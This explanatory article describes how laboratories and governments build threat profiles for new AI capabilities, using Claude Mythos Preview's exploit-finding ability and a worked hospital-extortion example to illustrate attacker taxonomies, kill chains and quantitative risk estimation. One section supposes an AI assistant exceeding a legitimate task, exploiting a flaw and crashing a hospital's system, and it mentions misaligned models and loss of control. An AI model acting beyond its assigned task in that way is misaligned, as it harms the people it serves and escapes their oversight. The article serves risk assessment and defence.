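# Assessing the threat from a new AI capability before it spreads

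## What a threat profile is, and why new technology makes one hard to draw up

A threat profile describes the dangers of a new capability: who could use it, what harm they could do and to whom, how they would do it, how likely that is, and how bad it would be. AI laboratories and governments draw up threat profiles for general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train these models on broad data and often learn what a model can do only after building it.

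Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, faced this problem in early 2026, when a model still in training, later named Claude Mythos Preview, showed signs of unusual ability. According to the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), the company held a 24-hour internal review, its first of the kind, before it gave staff wide use of an early version on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could, without human guidance, find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

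On 7 April the company announced that only selected organisations would get the model. According to Anthropic's announcement of the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), many of them had already been using it for several weeks. The company therefore had well under six weeks of internal use to judge what harm the model could do before outsiders had it. It also had no ready-made rule to apply, because according to the system card, the decision to withhold the model did not follow from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

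### The basic terms

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone uses it for harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, includes in the term how well the model does the task and under what conditions. A capability is best defined narrowly. The research group Epoch AI separates finding a weakness in software from developing an exploit, a way to take advantage of that weakness, and points out that an attacker needs both. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's skill at building exploits and joining them into complete attacks as a primary reason Anthropic restricted its release.

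A hazard is anything that could cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Claude Mythos Preview was a hazard on Anthropic's own network before any outsider could access it, and the 24-hour review was meant to guard against damage the model might do to the company's systems while working on them.

Vulnerabilities, by contrast, are in whatever might suffer the harm. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a source of threat could exploit. The 27-year-old flaw was a vulnerability long before the model existed. The software's maintainers have since patched it, which removed the vulnerability but did not change the model's capability.

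A threat actor is a person, group or state that might use a capability to cause harm. A threat is a circumstance or event that could cause harm, such as a criminal gang using an AI model to break into a hospital's network through an unpatched flaw. NIST also counts accidents, equipment failures and natural disasters as sources of threat, so not every threat has an actor. When a threat does have an actor, its likelihood depends on what the actor wants, what they can do and whom they target.

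Risk combines the harm an event would do with the chance that it happens. For an attack, NIST splits that chance in two and ties it to a stated period, such as the next six months. In its simplest form the calculation is:

risk = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt does harm × size of the harm

NIST does not require assessors to multiply the terms, and they often have only rough grades such as "low" and "high" to work with. The formula is still useful for showing how little can be concluded from a capability alone. The British government's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders,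 and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether attacks on well-defended ones would succeed. These results help assessors estimate the middle term of the formula for one class of victim, but not who would attempt an attack or how much harm a successful one would do.

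### Profiles, models and comparisons

A threat model describes, step by step, one path from a capability to a harm. A full threat profile brings together all the paths that matter, with a judgement of how likely and how bad each is. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for AI developers, uses "threat profile" more narrowly, for a single combination of malicious task, actor, way of using the model and mechanism of harm. In that sense one capability has several profiles, since a criminal organisation and a state would use automated flaw-finding differently. The narrower usage is practical because it makes an assessor specify who would misuse the capability and how, instead of just writing "hackers".

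A decision-maker can learn little from any of this without a baseline, which is the risk or performance that exists without the model under assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, the baseline includes what skilled human attackers, existing scanning software and earlier AI models can already do. Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with the model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to that already posed by existing tools and models.

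Baseline, uplift and marginal risk are easy to confuse. In the British test, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Comparing the new model with an older one gives some idea of the baseline and of the advance on it. The figures do not measure uplift, because no human attackers took part, with or without help. They also do not measure marginal risk, which depends in addition on what attackers could already do to the same victims and whether they would change their methods. A model might give a beginner enormous uplift but add almost no risk if a free model that gave the same help was already available.

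### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". People cannot easily predict a technology's effects until engineers have developed it extensively and many people use it. By then, firms, customers and infrastructure depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

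Foresight about AI has a mixed record. In 2019 the US company OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a text-writing model. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, recalls that OpenAI did this as a general precaution, without knowing what it had. He thinks that the worry was reasonable at the time and that the model looks harmless in hindsight. Claude Mythos Preview differs because Anthropic had identified a specific ability and had thousands of newly found flaws as evidence of it. Even so, Mowshowitz's view that open access would have brought "chaos" is an untested forecast, because Anthropic did not give the public access.

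The information needed for a threat profile is even harder to get for general-purpose models. NIST notes that developers cannot anticipate every field where people will use these models, and that serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, only some of which the model helps with. The other tasks may require equipment, materials or distribution that software can't supply. Assessors also struggle to imitate an attacker realistically, because they may lack the attacker's time or specialist knowledge, and some of what an attacker would do is too dangerous or unethical to rehearse.

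Collingridge's answer was a form of trial and error in which people introduce technology in small steps, keep its design flexible, leave decisions in many hands and learn quickly from mistakes while they do little damage. This advice assumes that mistakes can be reversed, but some ways of releasing an AI model cannot be undone.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable to serious damage.

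The two dilemmas overlap, but they differ in what goes wrong when people wait. For Collingridge, waiting means losing control, because by the time a technology's effects are plain, it is too embedded to change. Bengio and colleagues emphasize the harm that could occur during the wait, which could be grave even if governments kept every power to act. They also warn that a hasty rule can become entrenched, a risk largely absent from Collingridge's account, where the problem at the early stage is ignorance.

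They also differ in timing. In Collingridge's picture, knowledge improves as a technology matures. AI keeps changing while people study it, so evidence gathered on one model may describe something that few people still use. In April 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its next best model. By October, a notice on the same page listed Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the company's most capable models. NIST warned in 2012 that any risk assessment stays valid only for a time, because threats and surroundings change. With AI, the technology being assessed also changes within months.

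Some of the missing evidence already exists, but developers keep much of it to themselves. They know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues count this imbalance in information, along with gaps in the science, as a cause of the evidence dilemma. Disclosure would resolve part of the dilemma, whereas Collingridge's information problem was mostly ignorance that everybody shared, which only time and use of the technology could reduce.

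### Four moments for an assessment

Laboratories can assess a model before internal use, before release to selected partners, and before and after public release. At each stage they have more evidence but fewer options. NIST advises developers to start even earlier, before training, by drawing up threat profiles from models already in use that resemble the planned one.

Before internal use, the developer still has almost every option open. It can change the training, delay the model, keep it on an isolated network, limit which employees may use it and log what they do. A 24-hour review can catch gross misbehaviour, but hardly anyone has yet tried the model on real work, so the developer knows little about it. Waiting is risky even at this stage, because the model's weights, the numbers that encode everything it has learned, already exist and a thief or a disloyal employee could copy them.

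When a developer releases a model only to partners, outsiders can use it, but the developer still chooses who they are and what they may use it for, and can cut them off. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven large organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, for defensive work, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The value of such a head start depends on the people who repair the flaws, and Anthropic later reported that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws found with models of this class. The assessment of the model was still unsettled at this stage. In the system card, Anthropic admits that it discovered late some oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

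Before public release, the developer can still add safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers or checks on users' identities. It can also offer different levels of access or delay the release. NIST suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they expect in the real world, because attackers may keep learning how to misuse the model after release. Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards first on a less dangerous model. In October 2026 it opened a three-tier programme in which security professionals apply for the level of access that suits their work.

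After public release, evidence about real users finally becomes available. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten filters, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model. But each of these steps now disrupts people who have come to rely on the model, which is a small-scale example of Collingridge's problem of power. Withdrawing the model also does nothing about an exploit that someone has already built and saved.

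Publishing the weights removes most of these options. Anyone can then download the model and run it privately, where the developer cannot observe its use or block an account. Users can remove safeguards with a little further training, and nobody can oblige them to install a corrected version. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual misusers, but determined ones will find or keep another. The remaining options are to patch software, strengthen defences and prosecute offenders. An assessment before such a release therefore has to cover what people could make of the model later, with its safeguards gone and with better tools around it. Keeping weights private delays the spread of a capability for only a limited time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading private models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable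 ones.

Proponents of assessing a threat before imposing controls want the controls to fit the danger. A threat profile shows which actors and which steps matter, so that a laboratory or government can put safeguards there and spare legitimate users, including defenders who need the same capability. It also gives officials reasons they can explain to the people the controls burden, and a record to compare with later events. Experts disagree about whether controls should wait for a profile. The evidence for one comes from expert estimates, tests of models, trials in which people attempt tasks with and without a model's help, and observation of real misuse and accidents.

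## Threat modelling: tracing the path from a capability to harm

Threat modelling began in computer security, as a way for engineers to find the weaknesses in a system before attackers do. Adam Shostack, a security specialist who worked on the method at Microsoft, reduced it to four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? A team usually answers the first question with a diagram of the program, showing where data comes in and who can access it. The diagram keeps the second question manageable, because any failure must occur in some part of the program it shows.

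Another tool is the "kill chain", which the US defence company Lockheed Martin developed by studying real break-ins. It divides a cyberattack into seven stages. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the means of attack (weaponization), gets it to the victim (delivery), uses a flaw to run it (exploitation), secures a foothold (installation), directs the captured machines from outside (command and control) and finally steals, destroys or extorts (actions on objectives). A defender who breaks the chain at any stage can stop the attack. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a much more detailed catalogue, ATT&CK, of the techniques attackers have used in known incidents.

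### What changes with a general-purpose model

Engineers ordinarily model threats to a system they own. An AI laboratory owns the tool an attacker might use, while the systems at risk belong to other people, most of whom the laboratory has never dealt with. It is also impossible to diagram everything a general-purpose model might do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what products they build around it. They consider existing methods for anticipating misuse immature.

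Shostack's last two questions, what to do about the threats and whether that work was good enough, also become harder to answer. A laboratory can restrict who uses its model or train it to refuse certain requests, but it can't patch somebody else's server. And an answer to the last question may hold only until the next version of the model.

Zhang (2026) describes a further drawback of the kill chain in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Like ATT&CK, the kill chain records what attackers have done, but someone assessing an unreleased model has to reason about people who have not acted yet and who may gain new abilities from the model. The assessor therefore needs a description of the attacker as well as of the attack.

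### Stating the capability

Suppose a laboratory discovers that its new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that small hospitals use. Everything said here about the hospitals and their attackers is an assumption that a real assessor would have to check.

The assessor starts by writing down what the model did, on which software, with which tools and with how much human help. "The model is good at hacking" is too vague to use. A usable entry might read: "Given a copy of a patient-records program, the model finds unknown flaws and writes working exploits without expert guidance, but nobody has tried it against a live hospital network." Without the final clause, readers might assume that the model can do the rest of the attack.

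The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives similar advice in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It recommends that companies state which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and which vulnerabilities and intentions the threat model covers. It also describes threat modelling as typically starting with the worst outcomes. Working backwards from an outcome can reveal paths in which the new capability is only a small part. But when a laboratory has just been surprised by one specific ability, it makes sense to work forwards from that ability first.

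### Describing the actors

Describing an attacker as "criminals" is about as uninformative as describing a capability as "good at hacking". Zhang proposes describing a threat actor by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table shows the range of each attribute and the tier Zhang assigns to a group of five financially motivated criminals. Such a group could plausibly be the attackers in the hospital case.

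| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Zhang's criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into existing apps | Makes breakthroughs in the field | Builds tools and workflows around models |
| Prior domain knowledge (expertise without AI) | None | Intuitive mastery | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more people | A few people with an informal leader |
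| Operational infrastructure (assets already at hand) | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Purpose-built and under the group's control |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Six months or more | A day to a week |

Separate attributes show where an actor is weak. This group has money and can handle AI models, but it knows little about its targets. Zhang expects a model to help it most by filling that gap. Zhang's other example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, with little money but several months to spare. That person already has much of the knowledge, so a model might be more useful as a planning assistant. An assessor who described both only as "moderately capable" would probably run the same tests for each.

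Zhang based the boundaries between tiers on evidence where it existed. For money, one source was a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For time, Zhang combined data on how long terrorists planned attacks with data on how long intruders went unnoticed in computer networks. As Zhang acknowledges, the two kinds of data cover different phases of an operation, so the boundaries are approximate.

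Applying the tiers also takes judgement. The criminal group rents its infrastructure, but Zhang puts it in the tier for infrastructure that an actor owns and controls. Another assessor could reasonably choose the tier below. A larger problem is that all six attributes concern what an actor can do and leave out motive. In the hospital case, the assessor would need to add why the group would choose hospitals, which might depend on whether hospitals pay ransoms and how hard the police pursue their attackers.

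Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adds the deployment environment to the analysis, alongside the threat source and the enabling capability. For cyberattacks, the environments it describes are hidden criminal infrastructure, a large network of hijacked machines and a clandestine state operation. The threat sources range from attackers who want to automate and scale up their work to state-backed organisations running long campaigns. The capabilities include general skills such as reasoning and coding, as well as knowledge of security.

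But all three environments are on the attacker's side. For small hospitals, the victim's environment probably matters more: whether anyone monitors the network at night, how old the software is, and whether the hospital can treat patients without it. An assessor who uses the scheme should describe both the attacker's and the victim's environments.

### From target to harm, step by step

The assessor then chooses a target and a harm. An attack on a hospital could expose patients' records, force the hospital to pay a ransom or delay treatment. Each harm needs its own threat model because the paths to them differ. A thief who copies records wants the hospital to keep running and notice nothing, whereas an extortionist needs to disrupt it. The example here is extortion that locks the records system and delays care.

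Past incidents help break the path into steps. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 cases, collected by Google's threat-intelligence group, in which people had used or tried to use AI in cyberattacks. They used these cases and other records of attacks to help choose seven common types of attack to study, including phishing, malware and attacks through unknown flaws, favouring types that were frequent, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The cases are good evidence of what attackers were already trying, but they provide little evidence about uses of AI that nobody had yet attempted.

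Each step needs a baseline that records how hard it is today for the actor in the profile, without the new model. The baseline depends on the actor because what stops five amateurs may be routine for an intelligence service. It also helps to note whether attackers already use AI at that step. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) grades each step of an attack by the evidence for AI's effect: no demonstrated effect, demonstrations in research papers, early cases in real attacks, or large-scale use. The ratings are dated, but an assessor can reuse the scale. A low grade doesn't prove that AI is useless at a step, because most reports of attacks describe the damage but not how the attackers carried out the attack.

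### Finding the bottlenecks

Help from a model matters most at the steps that hold attackers back. If a gang can already do something easily, a model that does it faster may change little. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for steps that used to demand a lot.

To locate those steps, the researchers asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. The experts imagined a colleague of average skill doing the work without AI. For each stage, they estimated days of labour and direct expenses, and the researchers converted the labour into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's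 total resources.

Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%. These averages rest on few cases, so a single attack can change them greatly. The final stage cost $525,000 on average where it was a bottleneck, but $16,500 when the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign is excluded.

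The 10% rule gives assessors a consistent starting point, but it has three weaknesses for threat modelling. Cost is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a step might be cheap for anyone with the right contact inside a hospital and impossible for everyone else. The imagined attacker is a professional at Google, who may not face the same bottlenecks as Zhang's criminal group. Finally, all 13 attacks actually happened, so the sample leaves out attackers who got stuck and gave up, and their failures would be the best evidence of which steps stop people.

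The next table traces the path to harm in the hospital example for the criminal group described above. It lists the defences at each step, and the last column gives the test or observation that would change the assessor's mind.

| Step | Difficulty today for this group | What the model might change | Existing defences | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose hospitals | Low | Speed, and the number of targets | Few | Reports that gangs are surveying many small hospitals |
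| Find an unknown flaw and build an exploit | Very high; the group would have to buy one | Could remove the obstacle | The software maker's own testing and patches | The model's results on other hospital programs, using tools the group could get |
| Reach the vulnerable program | Depends on the hospital | Perhaps a little | Firewalls, strong login checks, staff training | A survey of how many hospitals leave the program open to the internet |
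| Spread through the network unnoticed | High if someone is watching | Unknown | Monitoring, separation of critical systems | A trial on a simulated hospital network with active defenders |
| Lock the records and disrupt care | Moderate | Little | Offline backups, paper procedures | A drill that times how long a hospital takes to recover |
| Collect the ransom | High, for reasons outside software | Little | Police work, controls on payments | Police evidence of how small gangs get paid |

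On these assumptions, finding and exploiting an unknown flaw is the bottleneck that the model might remove. How much this would increase the danger to the hospitals depends on the other rows. If the group can't spread through a monitored network, that step becomes the bottleneck, and hospitals with good monitoring gain time. Hospitals without monitoring would lose their main protection, which was the difficulty of finding and exploiting the flaw.

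The marginal risk also depends on the baseline, meaning how secure the hospitals already are. A hospital that is years behind on updates has publicly known flaws, so a gang doesn't need a new model to find more. The marginal risk could then be small even though the capability is impressive. It would be larger for hospitals that patch promptly, because patching doesn't protect them against a flaw nobody has reported. An assessor can't tell which case applies from the model's test results and would have to find out how the hospitals actually maintain their software.

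Tracing one attack on one hospital can also hide a danger of scale. If the model lets the group attack 50 hospitals in the time it once spent on one, the harm may exceed that of 50 separate incidents, because neighbouring hospitals could no longer take each other's patients and the same few repair firms would be busy everywhere. The Frontier Model Forum lists as unresolved the related question of whether to worry more about many slightly improved novices or about one actor who gains enough to mount a very large attack. For hospitals, the assessor should at least add a version of the path with many simultaneous targets.

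### Tests, owners and dates

Attaching a test or observation to each step keeps the assessor's attention on the whole path. Rodriguez and colleagues found that cyber tests of AI models focused much of the time on exploiting flaws and often neglected the later stages of an attack, such as avoiding detection and keeping access. In the hospital example, a laboratory could run its exploit test a hundred times and learn nothing about whether an intruder would escape notice. Some of the missing evidence is not about AI, and the laboratory may have to ask hospitals, software makers or the police for it. An assessor can also estimate a probability for each step, but this brings its own difficulties.

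The steps also indicate where a safeguard would help most. The laboratory could restrict the model's ability to write exploits but give the software's makers early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If the makers issue patches, someone has to update the second row of the table to reflect them.

A threat model therefore needs a named owner and a date for revision. Without an owner, the police report that ought to change the last row may reach someone who doesn't know the table exists. The Frontier Model Forum tells companies to update threat models when they learn something new about attackers, incidents or capabilities, or find that an assumption was wrong. In the example, a new version of the model or an open-weight model with the same ability should trigger a revision at once. On the fixed date, the owner can check for slower changes that nobody reported. When models change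 every few months, an annual review will often come too late.

Risk managers in other industries keep such records in a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register also record the scope, the assumptions, how people identified each risk and what changed between versions. With that history, a reader can tell whether an estimate fell because hospitals improved their defences or because the assessor changed an assumption.

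### What company frameworks contain

Many large AI developers have published frameworks comparable to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal paths. xAI gave the most detailed path, with five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. No company published estimates of how likely and how severe its scenarios were, and none committed to using the results of red-teaming (attempts by testers to misuse the model) to update its threat models.

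These scores describe what companies promise in one type of document. The researchers recognise that a company may do careful threat modelling and keep it private, and they did not score the versions that Anthropic and Meta published in 2026. Their employer, SaferAI, had also helped one of the twelve companies, G42, to write its framework. The Frontier Model Forum reports that several member companies do use threat modelling for cyber risks, which could be true even though so little of it is public. The Forum's report doesn't make clear how many do it thoroughly, because the PDF says that companies "should" set out clear kill chains, while the web version says that they "often" do.

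Descriptions of attackers vary just as much. Zhang collected every description in the same twelve companies' policies as of April 2026. Magic, a developer of coding models, imagined an attacker as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and a $1 million computing budget. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attackers. Anthropic described several for biological and similar weapons but none for cyberattacks, the field in which its own model had caused such concern that month. Two companies can therefore report on "cyber risk" with very different attackers in mind, and their results won't be comparable.

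The companies' thresholds show how a threat model can leave out a victim. As the Frontier Model Forum listed them in February 2026, Meta's cyber outcomes included an automated break-in to a large corporate network with every patch installed and strong login checks. The second involved unknown flaws in popular software that follows the best security practice, and the third was fraud and scams. A small hospital with a niche records program and no security team arguably falls outside all three. Several companies use well-protected targets as a marker of danger, which is sensible for measuring a model's skill but a poor way to find out who will be hurt first.

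Most companies also appear to choose the risks they track before they model any threats. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve tracked between two and four areas, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, usually without explaining why they had left others out. Cohere, which did explain, said it left out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models acting autonomously because research on them was immature and often lacked clear threat models. This reasoning can become circular. If a company models only the risks it tracks, and tracks only risks that already have a threat model, it cannot add a new kind of danger to its list.

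Ziosi and colleagues reach a similar judgement from a wider review. They write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They also find that many company frameworks focus more on what models can do and how they tend to behave than on where and how people deploy them. The hospital example suggests why this is a problem. Four of its six steps depend mainly on the hospital, its defences or the criminals' business, and only one depends mainly on the model's skill.

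### Harms nobody has imagined

A threat model can include only the harms that somebody has thought of. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies between 0% and 10% on their processes for identifying new kinds of risk. AI incident databases are of limited help because they contain only events that have already happened. Ziosi and colleagues note that these databases also depend largely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attracted publicity over the most likely or severe ones.

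Engineers in older industries have methods for imagining what could go wrong. In one, a group goes through a system with prompts such as "more", "less" and "no", asking what would happen if each part behaved that way. In another, the group starts from a bad outcome and works back to possible causes. In the hospital case, someone using the first method might ask what happens if the model finds far more flaws than the software maker can fix. The maker might neglect ordinary maintenance or withdraw the program, which would cause harm even without a successful attack. These methods take little effort and are worth using, but their designers had bounded systems in mind, and Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the methods work well for general-purpose models, which are more complex. Published lists of AI risks also reduce blind spots, but they look more complete than they are.

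### When the model itself causes the harm

The paths described so far assume a person who intends harm. A model may also do damage while carrying out a legitimate task. For example, a hospital might ask an AI assistant to check its computer system for flaws, and the assistant might exploit one and crash the system. Models have sometimes acted beyond the tasks people gave them, so a threat profile should include this path too.

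Zhang's six attributes are of little use here, because the relevant facts are the model's permissions and tools, how it tends to behave when a task proves difficult, and how soon a human would notice. The path starts with an ordinary instruction. Its bottlenecks are limits on access and points where a person must approve an action. An attacker's greater skill no longer explains how the model gets past them. An assessor can still break the path into steps, list defences and attach tests.

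Companies have less to go on when assessing misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for such models exploratory and illustrative, and did not specify how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that the measures against loss of control planned in the twelve frameworks were mostly directions for research. One obstacle is that threat models usually get their realism from the record of what attackers have done and what it cost them, and there is no record of similar length for how AI models behave.

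### How much of the path to publish

A finished threat model shows which step holds attackers back, which defences are missing and which victims are most exposed. Hospitals need this information, but extortionists could use it too, and the more precise it is, the more it could help them. Saying that small hospitals often lack monitoring reveals little, but naming a program, its type of flaw and the hospitals that run it could save a gang months of work. For biological weapons, the main obstacle may be a missing piece of practical knowledge, and even naming that obstacle could help someone.

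Secrecy also has drawbacks. Zhang observes that keeping the details of model tests private may limit the spread of dangerous information but makes it harder for outsiders to compare the tests or check their quality. The same applies to threat models. A company could exaggerate an obstacle later in the path to harm to justify releasing a model, and the public would have no way to notice. Hospitals that never see the analysis can't correct its assumptions about their networks.

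A reasonable compromise is to write two versions of the threat model. The public version can describe the capability, the type of actor, the harm and the steps in general terms, along with the evidence that would change the assessment. It needs about as much detail as the table above. The restricted version would contain the specific flaws and test results, and would go to the software's makers, government evaluators and independent reviewers bound to confidentiality. Outside review has some precedent. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it expected audits of its security to include independent validation of the threat modelling. That expectation applied to protecting its models against theft, and Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent for the threat models of its main risk areas.

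## Expert judgement and numerical risk estimates

Grades such as "low" and "very high" can show which step of a hospital attack holds a gang back, but they are too coarse to show whether a new model makes the attack twice or ten times as damaging, or whether the extra harm would justify restricting a model that defenders also want. Those decisions need numerical estimates, and investigators have tied too few attacks to help from AI to calculate them from past cases. Assessors have therefore borrowed a method from the nuclear industry, where serious accidents are also rare. They split the event into parts, ask specialists to estimate each part and combine the answers.

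The research organisation SaferAI has worked this out in detail for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider field of risk, each with a particular attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
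4. Pick measurable indicators of a model's ability, usually scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total harm, along with its uncertainty.

For deliberate misuse, the second step produces four quantities, which the assessor multiplies:

expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

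The number of actors and the number of attempts are separate because a model can affect them separately. It might draw in people who would otherwise never have tried, or let existing gangs work faster.

### The hospital example in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 50 groups attack small hospitals, each makes 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success does $2 million of damage. That comes to 500 attempts, 10 successes and $20 million of damage a year. Now suppose a new model lets every group triple its attempts and raises the success rate to 5%. The groups would make 1,500 attempts a year and succeed 75 times, for $150 million of damage. The marginal risk from the model is the increase in yearly damage, $130 million.

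Tripling the attempts alone would raise the damage to $60 million, and the better success rate alone would raise it to $50 million. Together, the two changes would multiply it by 7.5, to $150 million.

The 2% success rate can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack. Suppose a group gets a working exploit in 10% of attempts, reaches the vulnerable program in half of those, spreads unnoticed in half of the remaining attempts and then locks the records in 80% of those. Its success rate is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02, or 2%. If the model raises the first figure to 25% and changes nothing else, the success rate becomes 5%. Even if the model provided a working exploit every time, the rate would reach only 20%, because the other steps would still stop four attempts in five. The multiplication is valid only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that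 the earlier steps succeeded, and Murray and colleagues word their questions to experts that way.

Now suppose the assessor has no idea how much the model helps with exploits. The success rate could be anywhere from 2%, if the model doesn't help, to 20%, if it removes the obstacle completely. The other inputs stay fixed, including the number of attempts at 1,500.

| Success rate with the model | Successes per year | Damage per year | Damage added by the model |
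|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | $60 million | $40 million |
| 5% | 75 | $150 million | $130 million |
| 20% | 300 | $600 million | $580 million |

Tenfold uncertainty in any one input produces tenfold uncertainty in the answer. If all four inputs were uncertain tenfold, the highest and lowest answers would differ 10,000-fold, but all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either extreme. When the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the width of the range on that scale grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so four tenfold ranges combine into one of about 10^√4, or a hundredfold. If a single mistaken belief lies behind all four estimates, for example about how quickly gangs adopt AI, the errors no longer cancel and the range is wider.

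### How experts supply the inputs

In a Delphi study, experts make estimates, learn what the others estimated and then revise. SaferAI uses a version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the evidence and answers alone. The group then discusses where its members differ and why. Everyone answers again privately, and the organisers combine these second answers. Because the second round is private, people can change their minds more easily and the most confident speaker is less able to decide the result.

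For each input, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those bounds. Letting them state their own confidence is meant to curb the common habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. The analysts then fit a probability distribution to the bounds and best guess, which together form a three-point estimate.

An expert's lower and upper bounds matter even when an assessor wants only one number, because they affect the average. Suppose an expert thinks a successful attack on a hospital would most likely cause $2 million in damage, but could cause as little as $1 million or as much as $9 million. If these are firm limits, the formula SaferAI uses for such quantities gives an average of (1 + 4 × 2 + 9) ÷ 6 = $3 million. An assessor who used only the best guess would understate the expected damage by a third.

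A Monte Carlo simulation combines the inputs. It draws a random value for each input from its distribution, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this many times. The results show, for example, how often the annual damage exceeds $100 million. SaferAI draws all the inputs in a run from the same expert, so that each result reflects one person's view instead of mixing one expert's low estimate of attempts with another's high estimate of damage.

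The simulated spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about averages but not random variation from year to year, and it handles rare catastrophes badly. If one attack in a thousand causes most of the damage, experts who are thinking about a typical attack will miss it. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably understates the risk in such cases and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

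They also checked their baseline figures by sending twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert for review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. A test on one reviewer is weak evidence, but other assessors could easily repeat it.

### From a benchmark score to a risk

In the fifth step, the organisers show experts a benchmark task and ask them to suppose it is the hardest task a model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate how likely a gang with full access to that model would be to succeed at a given step of the attack. The organisers repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and draw a curve through the answers. When a new model appears, an assessor can run the benchmark and read a risk estimate off the curve without assembling another panel. This saves time, because a panel can require each expert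 to work part-time for up to a month on a single scenario.

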